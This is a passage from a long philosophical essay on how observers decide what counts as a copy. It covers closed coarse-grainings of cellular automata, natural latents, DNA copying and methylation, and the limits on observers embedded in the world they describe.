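The four conditions may still admit a parent that does very little. In one of Doubrovinski's examples, the rule copies any code that lies next to a special catalyst cell, then puts a new catalyst beside each copy. Doubrovinski therefore also measures the parent's contribution by the length, given the rule, of the shortest description of any machine that could replace the parent's. For the catalyst this is a few bits. But a search program could again serve as the short description, so even von Neumann's machine might get a low score. A second measure avoids this by using the length of the shortest proof that some machine would work for every number of copies. The observer must then choose a formal theory for the proof, and a stronger theory can make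 proofs much shorter.

### What the observer still chooses

Interventions can correct mistakes that come from observation alone, such as the false causal link that Misra's framework allows between a hollow ring and a small figure drifting inside it. Changing the composition of a GARD clump would help show whether its daughters inherit their composition or would have drifted towards it anyway. The results of such interventions don't depend on who carries them out.

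But an observer has to decide what to remove or change. Removing either the page or the photocopier stops the copying, so removal does not show which of them did it. Changing each is more informative, because a new mark on the page appears on later copies, while a new part in the photocopier leaves them as they were. In Doubrovinski's terms, the page acts as code and the photocopier as machine. The observer must also choose whether the parent is the page alone or both together. That choice doesn't affect the verdict here, because the page alone has no machine and the two together never produce another photocopier.

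Doubrovinski's definition requires only that some division into code and machine works, so the observer doesn't have to find the right one in advance. The tolerances k and c still have to be chosen. Replacing whole regions at random is also a choice, and the verdict about the bacterium depends on it.

Baselines are harder to choose outside a cellular automaton. On a grid, blanking out a pattern means setting its cells to the quiescent state. A bacterium removed from a flask could be replaced with either broth or a dead bacterium, and only the comparison with a dead bacterium would isolate the effect of being alive.

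Suppose a flask starts with two bacteria and enough food for about a billion, and the population doubles every 20 minutes. After five hours there are 65,536 bacteria, or 32,768 if the observer removed one at the start. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 0.69. After the food runs out, there are about a billion either way, and the logarithm is zero. If the observer had removed both, there would be none, and the logarithm would be infinite. The chemistry of division is the same in every case, and the first bacterium divided whether or not its removal would have changed the final total. To establish that it divided, an observer has to follow it and its daughters, which requires a way to pick out individuals.

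## Whether some descriptions are better than others

Anyone who follows a bacterium and its daughters has already decided what counts as one bacterium and how much the daughters may differ from it and still count as copies. If no such choice were better than another, a biologist would have no more reason to count cells than to count each cell together with the nearest speck of dust. One description could be better than another because it allows better predictions, because observers agree on it, or because it tracks the differences that the cell's copying machinery responds to.

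### Descriptions that predict themselves

A coarse-graining is closed if its present state predicts its own future as well as the full detail would. The description of the Game of Life in 0E0P metacells is an example. Where chance plays a part, the coarse state has to give the right probabilities. If φ is the map from a detailed state x to a coarse state, and x contains everything relevant to the next step, then φ is closed when

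P(next coarse state is z | x) = P(next coarse state is z | x′) for every z, whenever φ(x) = φ(x′).

Suppose a pattern has two variants, A and B. At each step, every copy independently has a fixed chance of producing one more copy of its own variant, and no copy ever disappears. An observer counts the copies without noting their variants. The table gives the chances for two copies if each A copy reproduces with probability 0.3 and each B copy with probability 0.5.

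| The two copies | No births | One birth | Two births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| One of each | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Both B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

If B's probability were also 0.3, the other two rows would match the top one. An observer could then predict the next number of copies from the current number alone, with n copies becoming 1.3n on average. But because the probabilities differ, an observer who knows only that there are two copies cannot tell which row applies, so the count is not closed.

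Past counts then help to predict future ones. Suppose there are now 150 copies, all of one variant, but the observer doesn't know which. If there were 115 a step ago, they are almost certainly A's, and there will be about 195 at the next step. If there were 100, they are almost certainly B's, and there will be about 225.

Shalizi and Moore think that observers in this position should add variables until the variables' current values are enough to predict their future values. They state that for any initial set of measurements, there is a unique coarsest description that includes those measurements and meets this condition. Here, that description consists of the number of A's and the number of B's. It leaves out the copies' positions, which don't affect the births.

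An observer who wants to predict therefore has a reason to treat A and B as one kind when their rates are equal, and to separate them when they are not. The rates are facts about the variants. They must also stay equal in later generations. Suppose both variants reproduce with probability 0.3, but half of B's offspring are sterile. A population of 100 A's grows on average to 130 and then 169, while 100 B's grow to 130 and then only about 165. An observer who checked only the first step would wrongly conclude that the difference between A and B didn't matter.

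*Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, 2025) explains many closed descriptions by symmetry. If exchanging some detailed states for others leaves all the transition probabilities unchanged, a description that groups those states together is closed. Turning an A into a B is an exchange of this kind only when A and B behave identically. If their rates differ, exchanging one A for another A still leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the separate counts of A and B remain closed.

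### Closure and intervention

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example from physics. A gas fills two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule has a fixed chance of moving to the other chamber. The number of molecules in the left chamber is closed, because it doesn't matter which molecules they are. Someone who wants to control how this number changes over time only needs to set its present value.

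They call a description that predicts itself in this way "informationally closed". They prove that this is equivalent to causal closure, which means that any difference that affects the coarse future already appears at the coarse level. *Emergence*, a 2025 survey of the idea across the sciences, gives the example of a computer program, where changing the code reliably controls the hardware, whatever the individual electrons are doing. The equivalence supports claims about interventions only if the detailed description leaves nothing out. Otherwise, as Rosas and colleagues acknowledge, it gives only a best guess at the causes.

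They also define a weaker property, computational closure. Grouping together all the histories that lead to the same forecast gives a process's causal states. These states and the transitions between them form the simplest machine that predicts the process as well as possible. A description is computationally closed if the machine for the coarse process is a coarse-graining of the machine for the detailed one.

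A count of copies can be computationally closed without being informationally closed. Suppose variants A and B reproduce with probabilities 0.3 and 0.5, but after each step every copy becomes an A or a B with equal probability. If the variants also start out random, the count behaves exactly as if every copy had a probability of 0.4. An observer who saw only the count would never discover that it left anything out, but someone who could see that two copies were both B's would put the chance of two births at 0.25, not 0.16. If an experimenter turned every copy into a B, there would be more births on average at the next step than the count alone predicts.

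### Nearly closed descriptions

Real variants rarely have exactly equal rates. Suppose two variants reproduce with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.31 at each step. If each starts with 100 copies, they differ by one expected birth at the next step, while chance typically changes the number of births by four or five, so the count is good enough for predicting one step. Over 90 steps, however, the population of the faster variant grows to about twice the size of the other. Whether an observer can ignore the difference therefore depends on how far ahead they want to forecast, which is again their choice.

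In "Real Patterns" (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a pattern is real if there is a description of the data that is shorter than listing every bit, whether or not anyone has found it. The description may have exceptions, as long as it is still shorter with them included. In his Game of Life example, someone who thinks in terms of gliders can predict much of a run without calculating every cell, at the risk of an occasional mistake.

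Copies are real patterns in this sense. Suppose a grid contains many figures of 100 cells, and each differs from a figure P in ten random cells. Listing the cells of one figure takes 100 bits. Describing it as P with ten changes takes about 44 bits, enough to specify which cells differ. If the figures differed from P in a random half or so of their cells, describing them as changes to P would save nothing. The saving shrinks gradually as the differences increase, so it doesn't set a sharp limit on how much a copy can differ from P.

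Dennett accepted that two people may find different patterns in the same data, one preferring a short description with many exceptions and the other a longer one with few. He thought there might be no fact about who was right, even though both patterns were real. His test therefore counts against the view that all descriptions are equally good, but it allows more than one good description.

### Several closed descriptions of one run

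Some closed descriptions are useless. If an observer puts every possible state into a single class, they can always correctly forecast that the system will stay in that class. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) points out that such a description meets the usual requirements for consistency between levels. A less obvious example comes from the parity rule, under which 1101 turns into two copies of itself. Each live cell contributes to two cells at the next step, so from then on the number of live cells is always even. "Even or odd" is a closed description, but the observer can't learn anything about copies from it.

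Rosas and colleagues deal with such cases by comparing the machines that predict each description. A quantity that is always even can be predicted by a machine with only one state, and so can pure noise. They treat both as equivalent to the single class that includes everything. This removes descriptions in which nothing predictable happens, but can leave several others.

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, looked for closed descriptions of the 256 simplest cellular automata, in which the cells form a line, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. They divided the line into blocks of N cells and looked for a map P from blocks to single cells, and a new rule g, such that

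P(N steps of the old rule) = one step of g on P(the starting row)

for every starting row. They found closed descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, later searched all two-state maps for blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 more pairs of rules in which one describes the other at a larger scale, but none for the remaining 16 rules. Nobody has proved that those 16 have no closed description in larger blocks.

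Not every grouping an observer might choose is closed. Under rule 146, a live cell stays alive only if both its neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live only if exactly one neighbour is. Suppose the observer divides the line into blocks of three and calls a block black if it contains any live cells, and white otherwise. The rows 000 010 000 and 000 111 000 then have the same description: white, black, white. This description is not closed, because after three steps the middle block is 101 (black) in the first case and 000 (white) in the second.

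Calling a block black only if all three cells are live gives a closed description. Under its rule, known as rule 128, a black block stays black only if both neighbouring blocks are black. Israeli and Goldenfeld also found a more detailed closed description of rule 146. It uses blocks of six cells and keeps 62 of the 64 possible blocks distinct.

Whether something reproduces can depend on which of these descriptions is used. If a run of rule 146 starts with a single live cell, no two live cells are ever adjacent, so no block of three is ever completely live.

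| Step | Live cells | Black blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 15 | 16 | 0 |
| 63 | 64 | 0 |

An observer who counts live cells finds that they multiply without limit, while one who groups the cells into blocks of three correctly predicts that the line will look empty forever. Both descriptions are closed, and neither leads to a false prediction. The cell-level description lets an observer predict more, but if that were enough to make it better, the most detailed description would always be best, and no bacterium would ever count as having a copy, because no two bacteria match in every detail.

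Some closed descriptions are useless, which also affects how to read the figure of 240. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, yet it has a closed description in which everything becomes white after one step. The five-cell sequence 01010 can never arise under rule 110, although it may be present in the starting row. If the observer calls this sequence black and every other block of five cells white, the description is closed because the rule never produces a black block. A pattern defined in this way could not reproduce, whatever else the automaton was doing.

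Closure can also leave open which things count as the same. Rosas considers a square network of 400 model neurons that stores the letters G, J and R in every rotation and mirror image. From a noisy starting state, the network settles into one of these stored patterns. One closed description records how strongly the network's state resembles each letter, however the letter is rotated or mirrored. Another also records whether the letter is mirrored. In simulations, descriptions of this kind predicted their own values 250 steps ahead much better than random groupings of the same size did. An observer who counts a mirrored R as an R and one who doesn't can therefore both have closed descriptions. The same applies to copies on a grid whose rule treats all directions alike, provided the copies stay clear of one another. Rotating a copy rotates its future and changes nothing else, so an observer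 may count rotated copies together or separately.

Israeli and Goldenfeld agree with Shalizi and Moore that the choice of description is both objective and subjective. The rule determines which descriptions are valid, and observers choose among them according to their interests. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) compares a coarse-graining to a map, which people draw for a purpose but has to remain predictive. So closure rules out many groupings but does not single one out.

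Conservation laws do not single out a best description either. The mass of a flask is the sum of the masses of its parts, however one divides it. *Time, Entropy, Coarse-Graining, Causality, and Life* (2026), a preprint, concludes that these laws favour no scale of observation, even though molecules and planets exist whether or not anyone observes them. It adds that a perfect observer who tracked every atom might see no sign of life. Such an observer might not think to look for bacteria but could count them, because the positions of the atoms determine how many there are.

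### Variables that different observers can translate

If closure leaves several descriptions standing, observers could still have a reason to prefer one that all of them can use. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one observer's concepts are sure to be translatable into another's. They consider two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each explains what X₁ and X₂ have in common by a hidden variable, called a latent, but the two latents may be different. Alice's latent, Λ, is natural if it meets two conditions:

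- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either thing alone is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Their example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. A thermometer gives the same reading in two distant parts of the gas, which satisfies redundancy. Given the temperature, the exact motions of the molecules in one part give no further information about those in the other, which satisfies mediation.

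The theorem covers any latent Bob might use that also satisfies mediation. Alice can be sure of working out her latent from his if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, it can be read from either X₁ or X₂, so it is part of what they have in common. Everything they have in common must pass through Bob's latent, so his latent must contain hers. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so if Alice can always work out hers, it must be a function of each of them, which is the redundancy condition. When the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result.

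Whether "is a copy of P" meets the conditions depends on how the copies arise. Suppose a master pattern, equally likely to be P = 00000 or Q = 11111, is copied into two separate regions, and each digit independently has a 10% chance of being wrong. "These are copies of P" satisfies mediation exactly, because once we know the master, knowing the errors in one region doesn't help us predict those in the other. It nearly satisfies redundancy. The more common digit in one region identifies the master about 99% of the time, and seeing all five digits leaves, on average, only 0.04 bits of the original one bit of uncertainty. If Bob records every digit in the first region, Alice can recover her answer from his record almost perfectly.

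Suppose the second region copies the first exactly, including its errors, so that both contain 00100. The description "these are copies of P" no longer satisfies mediation, because the master pattern does not explain why the regions share the 1. The natural latent is now the whole sequence, 00100. Natural latents therefore favour a standard of sameness that includes every inherited detail. Closure can favour a looser standard, because one may be able to predict the future number of copies from the current number without knowing which harmless errors they carry.

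When copying is inaccurate, there may be no natural latent. Suppose the parent is a random string and its offspring inherits each digit correctly 90% of the time. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent requires a fixed relation that always holds between X₁ and X₂, but here any parent can have any offspring. Using the parent's whole string as the latent would satisfy mediation, but someone who saw only the offspring would still have almost half a bit of uncertainty about each of the parent's digits.

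The yes-or-no fact of whether a parent has produced a copy can also fail the test. Suppose P is in the first region and has a 0.3 chance of appearing in the second. Someone who sees only the first region cannot tell whether P appeared in the second, so redundancy fails. More generally, two patterns may match without either alone showing that they do. Natural latents identify the content that the regions share, but not which region produced the other, just as the text common to two photocopies does not show which came first.

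Wentworth and Lorell assume that the observers already agree on the observables and on how to divide them into X₁ and X₂. Someone who counts aspen trunks and someone who counts whole clones have not agreed on this, so the theorem does not apply to their dispute. It also doesn't help when one observer reads five digits and another reads three, unless they compare only the three digits that both read.

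### Natural properties

The philosopher David Lewis used "natural" in a different sense. He held that a few properties are perfectly natural, meaning that sharing them makes things genuinely alike and that the basic laws of nature are about them. Mass and electric charge are plausible examples. Other properties are less natural the longer and more complicated their definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones. Someone who accepts this view would answer the ugly duckling theorem by giving very little weight to artificial predicates, such as being either the parent or the stone.

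Nelson Goodman doubted that any properties are special in themselves. His best-known example is the word "grue", which applies to green things first examined before a certain date and to blue things not examined by then. Before that date, every examined emerald is both green and grue, but the two words lead to conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined later. Goodman explained our preference for "green" by our long record of using it in predictions, whereas Lewis would say that green is the more natural property.

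A similar puzzle arises for copies. Suppose an observer calls a string a "schmopy" of its parent if it appears before midnight and has the same digits, or appears later and has every digit inverted. Every good copy so far has also been a schmopy. Goodman's explanation implies that if people had always spoken of schmopies, they would have as much reason to expect inverted strings after midnight as we have to expect ordinary copies. But nothing in a cell's copying machinery is set to change at midnight. This is a reason to prefer "copy" that doesn't come from our habits of speech. Goodman could reply, though, that calling the machinery unchanged already relies on ordinary words such as "same".

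Even if Lewis is right, perfectly natural properties do not give us the biologist's standard of sameness. The definition "shares every perfectly natural property of its parts and their arrangement" is short, but no bacterium's daughter satisfies it. A definition of *E. coli* in terms of mass and charge would be enormously long. Someone who defends the biologist's kind has to say that it is natural because of the regularities it takes part in, such as how fast such cells grow or which drugs kill them, and this is again an appeal to prediction. We also can't use naturalness to choose between "has the same DNA sequence" and "has the same DNA sequence and the same chemical marks on it", since both are respectable properties that biologists use.

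### What the copying machinery distinguishes

A cell's DNA-copying machinery responds to some of these differences and not to others. In 1958, Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl grew bacteria in a heavy form of nitrogen and then moved them to ordinary nitrogen. The cells copied their heavy DNA into lighter strands with matching bases. A centrifuge separated DNA with different amounts of heavy nitrogen, but the enzymes that copied the DNA did not respond to the difference. DNA polymerase, the enzyme that builds new strands, selects each new base according to the base opposite. It therefore applies its own coarse-graining, which treats heavy and light versions of a base as the same.

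Many organisms also attach small chemical groups, called methyl groups, to some of their bases. In mammals, the marks are mostly on C's that are followed by a G. The opposite strand also has a C followed by a G at the same place, so a fully marked site has a mark on each strand. Copying such a site takes two steps:

1. The strands separate and DNA polymerase builds a new partner for each. It uses unmarked bases, so each site now has a mark on the old strand only.
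2. Another enzyme, maintenance methyltransferase, finds these half-marked sites and adds a mark to the new strand. It usually leaves sites with no marks as they are.

The two enzymes in effect apply different standards of sameness.

| Difference between two stretches of DNA | Strands that DNA polymerase builds | Marks that the methyltransferase restores |
|---|---|---|
| One base, away from any marked site | Different | The same |
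| One methyl mark | The same | Different |

Without the methyltransferase, the marks would soon become rare. After ten rounds of copying, one marked molecule would become 1,024, but only 2 of their 2,048 strands would have the original marks. An observer who compared bases would count 1,024 copies, while one who required sites marked on both strands would count none.

Methyl marks on DNA can affect the whole organism. Linnaeus described a form of toadflax whose flowers have five similar petals in a ring instead of the usual two-lipped shape. Biologists later examined plants of this kind and found that a gene affecting flower shape had the ordinary base sequence but many more methyl marks, which kept it inactive. The plants can pass on this condition through their seeds. An observer who compared only the sequences would group these plants with ordinary toadflax and fail to predict their offspring's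 flowers.

In *Where are the bits in atoms?*, van der Wijngaart (2024) proposes, as a speculative hypothesis, a definition of information that includes the machinery that copies it. Two structures are variants of the same kind of information if one gave rise to the other, the same machinery copies both, and the same machinery turns each into its product. A gene and its mutant meet these conditions, because the same enzymes copy both and the same cell machinery makes a protein from each. The definition allows variants to differ without making everything a copy of everything else, since most arrangements of matter would not work in this machinery.

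### Symbols and matter

The theoretical biologist Howard Pattee argued that self-reproduction that can evolve without limit needs a physical distinction between symbols and the matter they control. He started from von Neumann's machine, which both carries out and copies its description. The machine can do both only if the description is physically separate from the construction process and stays unchanged while the machine reads it.

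DNA suits this role because changing the order of its bases makes little difference to its energy or stability. Physical law therefore permits a vast number of sequences and does not favour the one that a cell needs. A sequence has its effects because other molecules respond to it. In protein synthesis, for example, one set of enzymes attaches particular amino acids to small RNA molecules, and these RNAs match the amino acids to groups of three bases. The cell needs these enzymes to read its genes, including the genes that describe the enzymes. Pattee called this circular arrangement "semantic closure".

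On this account, the organism's construction machinery, not the observer, determines what counts as a symbol, because it responds to the order of the bases and ignores most of their other physical details. Marletto's argument that accurate reproduction needs a digital recipe leads to a similar division, although it starts from the laws of physics and the need to correct errors.

Pattee's condition is too strong for reproduction in general. As van der Wijngaart mentions, a growing crystal can repeat a defect in layer after layer, so it passes on a variation without anything like a separate description. The condition is also hard to apply to von Neumann's cellular automaton, where the tape and the constructor consist of the same kinds of cells and the tape differs only in what the constructor does with it.

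### Who identifies the readers

A sceptic can object that someone still has to decide which parts of the cell are the readers. An observer who treats the polymerase and the methyltransferase as a single reader would call an unmarked copy defective, because together they copy both bases and marks. Another observer, who counts only the polymerase as the reader, would call the same copy perfect. Van der Wijngaart's definition has the same difficulty because it depends on sorting structures into categories, and van der Wijngaart accepts that one may describe the same region as whole objects, as their parts or as atoms.

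The best reply is that interventions distinguish the two readers, the polymerase and the methyltransferase, whatever an observer calls them. If an experimenter disables the methyltransferase, the cell can go on copying the bases for a time, but the marks fade. Disabling the polymerase leaves the methyltransferase with no new strands to mark. Changing one base alters the base sequence of the next copies, and changing one mark alters their marks. An observer who treats the two enzymes as a single machine has to expect the same results as one who treats them separately. The two observers agree on what the cell will do with unmarked DNA, though they disagree on whether to call it a perfect copy.

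Interventions still leave the observer with some choice. A daughter cell builds its own polymerase molecules, and no two of these are in exactly the same state, so the observer also needs a standard for when two polymerases are of the same kind. Classifying them by whether they build the same strands from the same DNA would be circular, because the observer was using the polymerase to decide when two strands are the same.

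The circle does not make every answer acceptable. An observer can start with a rough grouping of molecules and strands and test whether it is consistent. Grouping ribosomes with polymerases would fail the test, because ribosomes build proteins, not DNA. But more than one grouping may pass. The bases and the methyl marks each have machinery that maintains them, so there are two workable standards. A biologist tracing ancestry may need only the bases, while one predicting the shape of toadflax flowers also needs the marks.

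Some systems have no separate reader. In a GARD clump, for example, no part reads the composition as a whole. An observer can still ask which groupings of clumps predict how they will grow and divide, but no enzyme's behaviour shows how similar two clumps must be to count as copies.

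## What an observer inside the same world can and cannot settle

An embedded observer is a physical part of the world it describes. Anyone who sorts clumps or bacteria into copies is an embedded observer, because that person is also made of molecules, and their idea of a bacterium is some arrangement of brain cells. This raises the question of whether such an observer can ever establish that a pattern has reproduced, since they cannot step outside the world to look.

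### The argument from embeddedness

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant compare two kinds of agent. An agent larger than its environment could hold an exact model of it and work out the result of every possible action. An embedded agent can't do this because it is part of the environment. A complete model of the environment would have to include a complete model of the agent, which would need to be as big as the agent itself. There is also no sharp boundary between an embedded agent and the rest of its environment.

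The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela are known for the dictum that everything said is said by an observer. Elshatlawy, Rickles and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers*, place them in a constructivist tradition, which holds that observers actively bring reality about by sensing and acting. Ideas like these suggest the following argument:

1. An observer's categories, such as "glider" or "copy", are physical states of part of the world, for example a brain or a detector.
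2. Those states arose from the world's regularities, through evolution, learning or design.
3. To check whether a category is a good one, the observer has to use further categories, such as "correct prediction" or "same result as last time".
4. The further categories are also physical states, with the same kind of origin.
5. So no observer can check its categories from outside the world.

The conclusion is hard to deny, but weaker than it may sound. Only observers have ever described the Moon, yet its mass doesn't depend on their descriptions. Step 2 can even be a reason to trust a category, because an animal whose category of food included nothing edible would have starved. But this shows only that the surviving categories were good enough for the animals that used them.

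Checks made from inside can also reveal mistakes. Until 2019, the kilogram was by definition the mass of one metal cylinder in a vault near Paris. When metrologists compared it with its official copies around 1990, they found that most of the copies had become heavier relative to it, by about 50 micrograms on average over a century. With only balances and other cylinders, they could tell that something had changed, but not whether the copies had gained mass or the original had lost it.

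### A world of two bits

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The theorem covers classical and quantum systems, whether or not they evolve deterministically. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains that an observer cannot tell two states of the whole system apart if the observer's own state is exactly the same in both. At least one such pair always exists when the observer is only part of the system. In the classical case, this is because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system.

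The smallest example is a world of two bits, one of which is the observer. The world has four possible states, written 00, 01, 10 and 11 with the observer's bit first, but the observer has only two. When the observer's bit is 1, the world may be in state 10 or 11, and the observer is the same in both.

The observer can still measure the other bit. Suppose a measurement flips the observer's bit if the other bit is 1 and leaves it alone otherwise. The new value of the observer's bit is the observer's record of the other bit.

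| World before | World after | Record | Actual value | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 01 | 11 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 11 | 01 | 0 | 1 | No |

An observer that starts at 0 always makes a correct record, and one that starts at 1 always makes a wrong one. The record itself doesn't show which case occurred. A second bit could store the observer's starting value, but then the observer would need to know that the second bit had worked. The observer can therefore have a correct record without being able to confirm that it is correct.

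### Questions that a device must get wrong

Breuer's theorem is about complete states, but the physicist David Wolpert has found limits that apply even to yes-or-no questions. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) traces these limits to the fact that observing and predicting devices are part of the universe they make inferences about. The limits don't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or a shortage of computing power.

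Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives a simpler version. Let U be the set of possible histories of the world. An inference device is a pair of functions on U. X(u) is the device's set-up in history u, including the question it is considering, and Y(u) is its answer, yes or no. The device infers a quantity Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is a set-up x such that

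whenever X(u) = x, the answer Y(u) is yes exactly when Γ(u) = γ.

The definition applies to observation, prediction, memory and control. Wolpert illustrates it with a world that has only three possible histories. He leaves the quantity Γ abstract, but it could be the number of gliders in some region.

| History | Set-up | Answer | Gliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| b | 2 | No | 1 |
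| c | 1 | No | 2 |

Set-up 1 gives the right answer to "Is there one glider?" in both a and c. Set-up 2 gives the right answer to "Are there two gliders?" in b, the only history where it occurs. So this device infers the number of gliders, even though it is inside the world. The standard is generous, because a device with set-up 2 answers no whatever happens. Wolpert acknowledges that, under the definition, a device counts as inferring something even if it is right by accident. A device that fails this standard would also fail any stricter one.

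No device can correctly answer every question about its own answers. If someone asks it "Will your answer to this question be no?", both yes and no are wrong. The same problem can arise with gliders. Suppose someone asks a device at 10 o'clock whether there will be two gliders in a region at noon, and the device has to answer by 11. The region already has one glider, and a mechanism will add a second only if the device answers no. Either answer will then be wrong, however much computing power the device has. But a second observer could read the device's answer at 11 and predict the number correctly, and the device itself could count the gliders after noon.

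Wolpert's other main result is that if two devices are distinguishable, meaning that every set-up of one is compatible with every set-up of the other, at most one of them can infer the other. For example, suppose Bob is asked whether Alice's answer is yes, and Alice is asked whether Bob's answer is no. If Bob is right, Alice's answer is the same as his, but she is right only if her answer is the opposite of his, so at least one of them must be wrong. This limits Misra's proposal that a second observer should expose the first one's false claims. The second observer may be able to infer all of the first one's conclusions, but then the first cannot infer all of the second's.

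### Recording two gliders from inside

Neither Breuer's theorem nor Wolpert's prevents an embedded observer from recording that there are two gliders in a particular region, because that statement leaves out almost everything about the world's complete state and usually has nothing to do with the observer's own answer. An observer made of 10 bits, in a world with 1,000 other bits, has only 1,024 states, too few to distinguish all 2^1,010 states of the world. But 10 bits are enough to store the number of 1s among the other 1,000, because there are only 1,001 possible answers.

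Counting is harder if the record is part of what the observer counts. Suppose the 10-bit observer wants to record the total number of 1s in the world, including its own, and writes the total in ordinary binary. If there are two 1s elsewhere, no number it writes can be correct. For example, writing 3, which is 11 in binary, adds two 1s and makes the total 4, while writing 4, which is 100, adds only one and makes the total 3.

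A different code avoids the problem. If the observer has 20 bits and uses a pair of them for each binary digit, with 01 for 0 and 10 for 1, then a ten-digit record always contains ten 1s. With two 1s elsewhere, the total is 12, and the observer can write 12 without changing the total. So the difficulty came from how the observer kept its records. Wolpert's theorem still guarantees that the observer cannot answer some question, but that question doesn't have to be about the number of 1s.

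People who build computers in the Game of Life often use gliders to carry signals, so an observer inside that world might contain gliders of its own and would have to specify that it was counting only those outside itself. The observer also cannot see the present state of a distant region, because a cell in Life can affect only its immediate neighbours at the next step. An event 100 cells away cannot affect the observer for at least 100 steps. The observer can record that there were two gliders in that region, or predict that there are two now.

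The observer also needs a way to detect gliders. Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* imagines scientists who have noticed a recurring pattern in their observations and found that gliders explain it. They want a detector that separates cases caused by gliders from those that arose by coincidence or in some other way. The scientists might work out from the explanation that a glider is a particular arrangement of five cells, although a lot depends on what it means to "understand" an explanation. Once they have specified the arrangement, any observer with access to the cells can look for it.

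A record of the number of gliders has to do more than correlate with it. In an example Wolpert gives, a scientist watches an encrypted video of a falling tree and cannot decrypt it. The scientist has not observed the fall, even though the video depends on what happened. For a similar reason, Wolpert criticises definitions of knowledge that would let a rock on the Moon know whether it is in sunlight just because its temperature changes with the light. To know something, a system has to be able to answer questions about it. The system doesn't have to be a conscious scientist. One of the devices in the 2007 paper consists only of hardware, with settings that select a question and an output that gives the answer.

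### Who identifies the observer

Anyone who reports that an embedded observer has recorded two gliders has to identify the observer as well as the gliders. Elshatlawy and colleagues define a minimal observer as a system with internal states X, inputs Y, outputs Z and a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. A rule f gives its next internal state from its present state and input, and a rule g gives its output. The outputs must also affect the surroundings, and through them the later inputs. A thermostat qualifies, but an electron doesn't, because it has no internal mechanism that updates its state in response to measurements.

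In their cellular automaton example, a block of cells is the observer because they designate it as one. They also claim that without observers there is no coarse-graining and no clear distinction between inside and outside. This is circular, because by their own definition an observer must already have a boundary. The claim about coarse-graining is also doubtful, because DNA polymerase treats heavy and light versions of a base alike in cells that nobody is studying. Either some coarse-grainings operate without observers, or an enzyme is an observer too.

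Soto (2024), in *Why does generalization work*, argues that pressure seems a natural quantity to track because it is related to things we already care about, such as temperature or whether a person could survive in a room. Soto suggests that each of us is a pattern that persists under a particular coarse-graining, and that we notice other patterns that the same coarse-graining picks out. A universe that looks random to us might contain observers we cannot recognise. In the discussion below the post, Soto adds that what counts as an observer also depends on the observer.

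People who commented on *Why does generalization work* raised physical objections. One is that parts of the world too far apart for light to pass between them cannot interact, so they cannot compute anything together. Another is that strange categories take more physical resources to recognise. To recognise red, an eye only needs to tell roughly whether light has a wavelength between about 600 and 800 nanometres. If "red" instead meant a scattered set of wavelengths such as 402, 505 and 780, the eye would need much more precise measurements. A third objection is that the look-up table needed to find an observer in a random sequence might be larger than the universe. Soto replies that any limit on the table's complexity would be arbitrary.

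Even a small table that assigns the reading "two gliders" to a stretch of noise has the same problem as the burning candle, because it does not determine what the noise would have been if there had been three gliders. If an unfamiliar arrangement did respond in the right way to different numbers of gliders, it would be an observer we had overlooked, and it would respond whether or not we recognised it.

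An observer also has to last long enough to make a record and use it. *Observer Theory* (Wolfram, 2023) describes observation as treating many different states as equivalent. A piston, for example, measures the pressure of a gas by responding to the combined force of countless molecules, not to each impact. In Wolfram's speculative theory of physics, an observer consists of different basic elements at every moment but treats its successive arrangements as the same. Wolfram concedes that this seems circular, because deciding when two states are "the same" also requires a standard of equivalence. He thinks a further assumption is needed to break the circle, probably that an observer is large enough for averages to be stable but tiny compared with the whole.

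In a cellular automaton, an embedded observer that counts gliders at step 0 and again at step 10,000 will have changed many of its cells in the meantime. To say that it is still the same observer, we have to decide which cells belong to it and how much it can change from one step to the next. Misra's framework requires the same decisions for organisms.

### When two observers share a category

If two observers both report two gliders, they may not mean the same thing by "glider", and whether they do is another judgement of sameness. Elshatlawy and colleagues offer a formal test. Two observers are equivalent if we can pair off their internal states, inputs and outputs, one to one, so that their rules match:

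φ_X(f₁(x, y)) = f₂(φ_X(x), φ_Y(y)) and φ_Z(g₁(x)) = g₂(φ_X(x)).

Here φ_X, φ_Y and φ_Z are the pairings of states, inputs and outputs. The paper proves that this is an equivalence relation, so if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. A looser standard, such as allowing disagreement about one grid in a hundred, doesn't guarantee this. If A and B disagree about one grid, and B and C disagree about a different one, then A and C disagree about two.

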